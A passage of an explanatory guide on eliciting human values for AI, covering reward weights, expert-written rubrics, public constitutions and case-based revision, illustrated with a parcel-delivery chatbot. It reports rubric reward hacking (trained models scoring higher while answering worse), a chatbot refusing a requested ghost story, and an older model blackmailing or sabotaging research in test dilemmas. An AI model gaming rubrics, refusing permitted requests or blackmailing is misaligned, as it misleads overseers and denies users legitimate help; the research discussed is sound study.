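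Suppose whoever wrote the delivery weights was thinking of daytime trips, and the software had to choose between 40 minutes for 5 euros and 30 minutes for 8 euros. The writer could have chosen weights that selected either trip, and chose ones that selected the slower. If the written weights are the true ones, the slower trip is better by one point, and with β = 1 the writer had a 73% chance of choosing weights that select it. If the true weights also include a 30-point penalty for waking a customer, the chance is still 73%, because daytime trips wake nobody. If a minute is really worth 50 cents, the faster trip is better by two points, and the chance is only 12%. If all three possibilities were equally plausible beforehand, their updated probabilities are as follows:

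| Possible true weights | Probability | Night trip, 10 minutes for 4 euros | Daytime trip, 40 minutes for 5 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 46% | −6 | −13 |
| As written, with −30 for waking a customer | 46% | −36 | −13 |
| As written, but −0.5 per minute | 8% | −9 | −25 |

Software that takes the written weights literally will deliver at night, but software that compares the worst cases will deliver by day, because the worst case is −25 by day and −36 at night.

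The caution comes from the list of possibilities and the rule about worst cases, not from anything the author wrote. If the list also included customers who love night deliveries, the written weights would support that possibility just as strongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using their method would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the author next, which here would be about night deliveries. They tested the method with simulated authors in simple grid worlds, so these experiments don't show how well the assumption about authors describes real people.

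Designers can apply the idea without the formula by recording which situations an author considered. They can also ask for a separate set of weights for each situation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes how a designer can write a reward function for each environment, which software then combines as evidence about a single true reward function. For the parcel service, the manager could write one set of weights for an ordinary weekday, one for a snowstorm and one for urgent medicines. If the three sets differ, the reward function may lack a feature such as urgency.

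### Scoring criteria from experts

An overseer who compares two medical replies may not know what a good one should contain, but doctors do, and they can write it down as a rubric. HealthBench, a 2025 test of chatbots' medical advice, contains 5,000 conversations and 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks whether a reply meets it.

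In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with rubrics and compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In the first, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and software adds up the weights of those the reply meets. In the second, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the reply one overall rating from 1 to 10. The second method did better overall, and in the main experiments it beat plain ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench.

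| What the judge had when rating replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench scores replies by rubric, so it favours models that have learned to satisfy rubrics. Still, asking experts what a good reply contains seems to help, even if a model drafts the criteria from an expert's answer.

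The evidence for also asking experts to rate each criterion's importance is weaker. Gunjal and colleagues labelled criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls. The model scored 37.2% when trained with the labels, 38.8% without them, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the choice of criteria appears to have mattered more than their weights.

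A criterion's influence also depends on how much the judge's score rises when a reply meets it, not only on its points. Suppose the score rises by 20 when a reply gives the right dose and by 5 when it is kind. If both criteria have equal points, the dose has four times as much influence, just as the effect of a weight on time depends on whether the designer records minutes or hours. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found such differences in real judges' scores and tried rescaling them so that every criterion had equal influence. In one test, the judge then ranked fewer groups of replies entirely correctly, 70.3% instead of 75.3%. This is partly because a small rise often means the judge can hardly tell whether a reply meets the criterion, and rescaling magnifies the judge's errors. A designer who wants the points to mean what the experts intended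 should therefore test the final ranking as well as the points.

### How models game a rubric

A rubric is more likely to fail when it is used to train a model than when it is used only for grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a medical model before and after training on rubrics. Three AI models acting as judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's replies were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

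Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics covered too little of what a reply should avoid. Criteria that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the weight in their training rubrics and 76.1% in HealthBench. Listing the facts a reply should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

Adding up the points causes a further problem. Suppose a rubric for a baby's fever gives 10 points for saying when to go to hospital and 2 points for each of eight pieces of general advice. A reply that doesn't say when to go to hospital can still get 16 of the 26 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether this matters by keeping the same criteria but changing how they were converted into a reward. A judge model then used separate criteria, written by doctors, to score whether the trained models' replies got the main decision right.

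| Reward used in training | Score on the doctors' separate criteria |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Sum of points | 26.0 |
| Sum of points, with different weights | 25.3 |
| Sum of points, with a limit on length | 27.1 |
| Credit only for groups of criteria met in full | 34.9 |
| One overall judgement in light of the criteria | 36.7 |

None of the weights the researchers tried would have solved this problem. An overall judgement recovered almost 40% of the loss. It resembles the outcome judgements that statisticians recommend, except that experts first told the judge what to look for. The rest of the loss may come from faults that no criterion mentions. The untrained model's high score also somewhat overstates its quality, because its cautious replies met few of the other criteria. The damage also depends on the task. Judges without a rubric almost always preferred the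 trained model in creative and other writing.

Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to game. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training. It also regrades replies with a stronger judge from another model family, which can reveal that the first judge was too generous. A stronger judge with the same rubric will still overlook whatever the rubric omits, so a designer should also have people compare some replies without the rubric.

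### Which question for which gap

The best question depends on what the designer doesn't know yet.

| What the designer doesn't know | What to ask for | Example for the parcel service |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter | Open-ended reasons | "What was wrong with this trip?" |
| How much of one feature is worth giving up for another | Comparisons that differ in those two features | "25 minutes for 6 euros, or 35 for 4?" |
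| What drove a surprising pick | The main feature, with "I don't know" allowed | "Was it the time, the price or the damage?" |
| How to treat a feature that past answers hardly covered | Comparisons that vary it, with its name stated at first | "These two differ mainly in noise. Which is better?" |
| What to do about rare disasters | A rule or a stated weight, then invented cases to test it | "May the van ever use the pavement?" |
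| Where stated weights apply | The situations their author had in mind | "Were you thinking of night deliveries?" |
| What a good result looks like in a specialist field | Experts' criteria, then an overall judgement | "What must a driver check before handing over medicines?" |
| What will happen | Records or a forecast, separate from any value question | "How often do bicycles break parcels?" |

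Unless overseers already think in parameters, as economists do, they should compare a few dozen trips before they state a weight. Even then, the weight they state will sometimes differ from the one their choices imply. Suppose an overseer says that an intact parcel is worth 30 minutes, but the overseer's choices imply 60. The designer can ask the overseer to choose between a damaged parcel after 20 minutes and an intact one after 65, at the same price. If a minute is worth 0.2 points, the damaged parcel scores three points higher than the intact one under the stated weight and three points lower under the inferred weight. Each weight predicts with 95% confidence that the overseer will pick the higher-scoring option, so a single pick is informative. The test isn't quite fair, though, because people tend to give the most important feature extra weight when they choose. The designer should therefore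 also ask for the reason, and then show the overseer a week of deliveries under each set of weights before deciding which to use.

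## Writing a constitution from judged cases

The wording of a rule in a constitution seldom determines what a system will do, and people who agree on the wording may want different behaviour. This is true even though rules look easier to discuss than reward weights, because anyone can read them.

### One rule, three cases

Suppose the delivery service adds a chatbot that answers questions about parcels. Everyone agrees that it should respect privacy, including Anna and Ben, who disagreed earlier about cargo bikes. Anna and Ben then judge three requests.

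| Request | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour has offered to take in the parcel for number 12 and asks when it will come. | Tell her. She is doing the customer a favour. | Don't. Delivery times show when a home is empty. |
| A daughter abroad asks whether her father, who is 84, has accepted this week's medicines. | Don't. He can tell her himself. | Tell her. He may be ill. |
| A customer asks who sent an unsigned gift that frightens her. | Tell her. A stranger has her address. | Don't. The sender chose to stay anonymous. |

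Anna and Ben's dispute about the neighbour is partly factual, and records might show how often burglars pose as neighbours. In the father's case, they disagree about how much privacy is worth compared with safety, which is an exchange rate like the one between minutes and broken parcels. In the gift case, both think they are defending privacy, but Anna means the customer's and Ben means the sender's. The rule "Respect privacy" doesn't specify the exchange rate or whose privacy to respect, so the language model applying it has to decide both. As with a latent weight, people can observe the rule's effect only in what the system does.

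In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of replies according to a written principle, and its choices replace those of human overseers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot this way on 75 principles based on public input, one of which was "Choose the response that least invades privacy." Read literally, that principle favours refusing to answer the neighbour and the daughter, however much good an answer would do.

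How often the privacy principle matters depends on the other 74 principles. The method draws one principle for each comparison, so an idea that appears in several principles has more influence. Only one of the 75 mentions privacy by name, while three contain the word "helpful". If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, the privacy principle decides about 1.3% of comparisons, though nobody voted on that share. Huang and colleagues knew about this problem and merged duplicate statements to reduce it. At the time, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using a constitution that contained the word "harmless" six times.

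Another of the 75 principles was "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the chatbot apologised and declined. A comparison model without that principle told the story. The chatbot was given only the principle's wording, though the people who voted for it may well have been thinking of frightening machines rather than ghost stories.

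### Voting on statements

The 75 principles came from 1,002 American adults, whom researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants answered the question "What rules should our AI follow?" on a web page by voting "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

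Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A statement with 90% support in one group and 81% in the other scores 0.73 and is included. One with 99% and 70% scores 0.69 and is left out, although with the actual group sizes (708 and 386) it would have slightly more supporters overall.

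*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' scores protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If a minority that makes up 5% of each group strongly rejects a statement, the statement still scores 0.90.

Participants mostly agreed, and votes on the median statement split about seven to one. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground, but vague statements also attract agreement. Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups ranked values, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Selecting for consensus thus tends to remove the statements a model could use to decide between conflicting principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

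The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two scored almost the same in mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%) and on a broad test of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%), and raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. So the text made some difference, but the researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

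Huang and colleagues also point out that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and having them judge particular cases.

### Ranking answers and revising the text

OpenAI tried this with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which plays much the same role as a constitution. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged answers to 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers by their own preference and explained their ranking. They also scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

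A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. Two random rankings agree on half of all pairs on average, so if OpenAI counted pairs, chance alone would give 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data before it was given the Spec, so its rankings might have matched people's nearly as often without it. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

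OpenAI used the disagreements in two ways. One was an automated loop in which a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer to people's. The other relied on a researcher, who read the judgements, drafted changes, and had a model check whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated loop missed, for example that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

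Some proposals led to changes in the Spec, but LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI held back two, on tailored political content and on erotica. Participants had judged each answer in isolation, so someone ranking a single persuasive political message couldn't see the effect of a system sending a million of them, each tailored to its reader. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised their own views in the new wording.

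### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise voting on statements because the results mix policies, goals and vague aspirations. (One of their examples of a supposedly shared value, that the AI should not give advice, had failed to win enough support.) They instead ask people what they pay attention to when making a choice that matters to them.

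In one trial, a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three deliberately divisive prompts. In one prompt, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. The chatbot summarised each person's answers as a "values card", which lists what the person looks for when choosing. A single word such as "honesty" can produce several cards, for example one about matching claims to the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstanding, and another about speaking from the heart.

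Participants then compared pairs of cards and chose the wiser value for a given situation. The researchers call one value wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because the wiser value captures what mattered about the other or balances it against further concerns. The answers form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to wiser ones.

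This resembles asking about weights, because nobody can observe wisdom, but the question fixes the situation, just as swing weighting fixes the range. It also lets people's experience influence the result. The values of women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top of the graph, although the researchers hadn't designated anyone as an expert and these women would have been a small minority in an ordinary vote.

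The results mostly concern how people felt about the process. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. As with the ratings of PriorWeaver, satisfaction doesn't show that the answers are right. People may approve a card simply because a language model worded it well. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't train a model on the graph, so nobody knows what behaviour it would produce.

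### Starting from cases

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a website where a community writes its own policies. Members vote on whether particular cases should be allowed, regardless of current policy, and discuss their reasons. They then use the cases to criticise, revise and propose policies. The running example is a university class.

This separates the vote on a case from the vote on a rule, so members can see where the two conflict. But the policies are for people, and those who took part in the discussion already know what the words mean. A chatbot given the same policy would lack that context, so the designer should give it the cases as well.

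The four projects would put quite different questions to Anna and Ben:

| Method | A question about privacy | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on statements | "The chatbot should respect privacy. Agree, disagree or pass?" | What counts as privacy, and what it is worth |
| Ranking answers | "Rank these four replies to the neighbour." | Which rule, if any, the ranking expresses |
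| Comparing values | "For the daughter's request, is it wiser to look to her father's independence or his safety?" | What the chatbot should actually write |
| Discussing cases | "Should the chatbot tell the neighbour? Which policy would allow that?" | Whether a model will apply the policy the same way |

### Deriving principles from picks

Software can also draft the rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with people's picks between pairs of replies and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same picks:

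$$c^* = \arg\max_{|c| \le n} \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big)$$

Here *c* is a list of at most *n* principles, *p*ₒ the original picks, and *p*ₘ(*c*) the picks that model *M* makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of picks that match. A language model proposes principles that might explain the picks. The software groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well these reproduce people's picks, and discards those that do badly.

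A high score means little until it is compared with both the model's score without the principles and how often people repeat their own picks. If the model matches 80 of 100 picks with the principles and 65 without them, the principles added 15 matches.

The formula also shows why these principles are no easier to pin down than weights. The score depends on *M*, so a list of principles that works for one model may fail for another that applies them differently. Several lists may also fit equally well. If the delivery chatbot's discreet replies are usually short, "choose the reply that reveals less" and "choose the shorter reply" will reproduce nearly the same picks.

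Finding a bad principle can still be useful. If the software finds that "choose the longer reply" explains most of the picks, the designer learns something the overseers might never have reported, and can decide not to train on that principle.

### Finding the cases that matter

Most requests to a chatbot don't test its constitution. To find ones that do, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, then ran them on twelve leading models. It found principles that contradicted each other, wording that allowed several readings, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a better reply from a worse one.

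The models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in other scenarios. Designers can therefore use disagreement to easily choose cases for people to judge. Suppose models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 scenarios, and violate the specification in 10% of those and 1% of the rest. Reading the 1,000 would uncover 100 violations and miss the 90 in the other 9,000.

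The missed ones may be more worrying, because there the models agree on the wrong answer. Disagreement doesn't always mean the text is unclear, either. Models from different developers have had different training, and the study found that model families consistently favour different values. A designer who wants to test the wording of a clause should therefore also run each model without it. If the models disagree just as much with the clause as without it, the clause isn't working as intended.

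### Why ask about principles at all

If a rule's effect is uncertain until a model applies it, a designer might prefer to train on thousands of judged cases instead. One objection is that outsiders couldn't check them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. A customer who reads that the chatbot tells neighbours about deliveries can object to that sentence, but couldn't find it stated anywhere in 50,000 judged cases.

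Klingefjord and colleagues would add that a published constitution doesn't show which principle produced a given reply. People can debate the text, but they need to test the model to know whether it follows the text.

Principles also apply to cases that nobody has judged. Suppose a landlord asks whether a tenant has been receiving letters from debt collectors. None of Anna and Ben's three cases closely resembles this, but a clause explaining that delivery records reveal how people live would cover it. However, an earlier study that *C3AI* describes found that while a few general principles about the good of humanity made chatbots relatively harmless, specific principles were better for steering the details.

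Overseers can also use principles to correct their judgements. Suppose they usually let the chatbot answer the daughter when she signs as Emma Taylor and refuse when she signs as Amina Hassan. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but a reward model fitted to them would learn the prejudice. If the designer shows the two cases side by side, an overseer who believes that the same request deserves the same answer will want to change some of the decisions. The political messages in OpenAI's study are similar, except that the harm comes from all the messages together, not from any single one.

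### Revising each against the other

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for working in both directions between cases and principles. A person starts with fairly confident judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person may revise either one, depending on how strongly they hold the judgement and how well supported the principle is. They continue until the principles and judgements fit together and they can accept both.

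For the delivery chatbot, Ben might begin with "never tell anyone but the customer when a parcel will come". Then he considers a customer who asked the depot to leave the parcel with the neighbour. He thinks it would be absurd to refuse to tell that neighbour, so he changes the rule to allow telling anyone the customer has named. Next he applies the new rule to the father and the medicines. The father hasn't named his daughter, so the rule forbids an answer, though Ben had wanted to give one. This time he might keep the rule and change his mind about the case, particularly if someone from the depot could knock on the father's door.

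The usual objection is that the resulting principles may be coherent without being right. Someone who starts with prejudiced judgements can find principles that fit them, and two careful people may settle on different principles. Consistency checks on reward weights are limited in the same way, since weights can be consistent and still be wrong.

Reflective equilibrium also doesn't settle whether to revise the rule or the judgement when they conflict. The evidence on unstable choices suggests that a judgement deserves more trust if the overseer repeats it on another day, knows the relevant facts, and keeps it when an irrelevant detail, such as a name, is changed. If a judgement passes all three tests and still conflicts with the rule, the rule is the better candidate for revision. Of the projects above, Huang and colleagues asked the public about principles and OpenAI asked about cases, but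 neither went back to participants with the conflicts between the two.

### What training and current practice add

A constitution has to teach a model as well as record what people want, and giving reasons seems to help with the teaching. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on an older Claude model that misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

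Conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma were even more useful. They worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better in a broader audit. To make them, the researchers divided Claude's constitution into sections, generated a difficult situation for each, and had Claude rewrite its draft reply in light of the relevant section. Without the rewrite, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of roughly 1%.

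The reasons may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions that led the assistant to explain itself could have improved its replies in other ways. But the comparison is still a reason not to write a clause as a list of correct answers. Training directly on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but not behaviour on separate audits, and a clause fitted too closely to a few judged cases could fail in the same way.

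Anthropic had already moved towards explaining its reasons. *Claude's new constitution*, which introduced the January 2026 version, says that such explanation makes good values more likely to develop in training. OpenAI's October 2026 revision also relies more on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These are meant to help models act sensibly in situations their instructions don't address while remaining faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision retires much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context to work out what people want.

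The new Spec limits that judgement. A model may consider what a user would want on reflection, but it mustn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). In the case of the father and his medicines, a delivery chatbot that is fairly sure he would want his daughter to know should, by the same principle, still ask him.

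Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. Easy comparisons between trips have the same weakness. An example in which the chatbot declines to publish every customer's address doesn't show what it should do about the neighbour. A constitution that leaves more to judgement needs more examples that are close calls.

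### Drafting one clause

The steps below combine these methods, using the delivery chatbot's privacy clause as an example. The numbers of cases are only a reasonable starting point.

1. Write the clause with its reason and the situations its author has in mind. A first draft might be "Tell only the customer when a parcel will arrive, because delivery times show when a home is empty." The author was thinking of burglars, which is worth recording.

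2. Collect about 60 cases. Some should come from real requests, and others from scenarios in which the clause conflicts with another one or in which several models disagree. Include pairs that differ in a single detail, such as whether the customer has named the neighbour. State the facts in each case so that nobody has to guess them, and set 20 cases aside.

3. Have overseers judge possible replies to the other 40 before they see the clause, and ask for their reasons. Repeat some cases a week later. If a reply's consequences matter and someone can observe or simulate them, collect hindsight feedback too.

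4. Give the clause to at least two models and have them choose between the same replies, once with the clause and once without. If the overseers disagree with one another, find out whether they differ about facts or about values. If the overseers agree but the models differ, the wording is probably unclear. If the models all agree on a reply that the overseers reject, either the clause or the judgement has to change.

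5. Show the overseers each conflict and let them revise either side. They might add "and anyone the customer has named for that delivery", and then, for the father, "If someone fears for a customer's safety, ask the depot to check on them." Ask whether the new wording expresses what they meant, which OpenAI didn't do.

6. Test the new wording on the 20 cases set aside. If the models matched the overseers on 14 with the old wording and 17 with the new, that is encouraging but weak. Even if exactly three cases changed, all three would go the same way by chance one time in four. Test the neighbouring clauses again as well, because an exception for safety may give a stalker a new way to ask about someone.

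7. Train a model with the clause and judge the replies it writes itself, since a model that can pick the better of two replies may still write a bad one. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts for measuring how well its models follow the Spec, and plans to add cases that come up in real use. The delivery service can do the same, and reopen the clause when a new case doesn't fit.

Some conflicts will remain after all this. If Anna and Ben have read each other's reasons and still disagree about the unsigned gift, no wording can satisfy both. Someone at the company has to decide, and should publish the case and the reason with the clause so that customers who disagree know what to object to.
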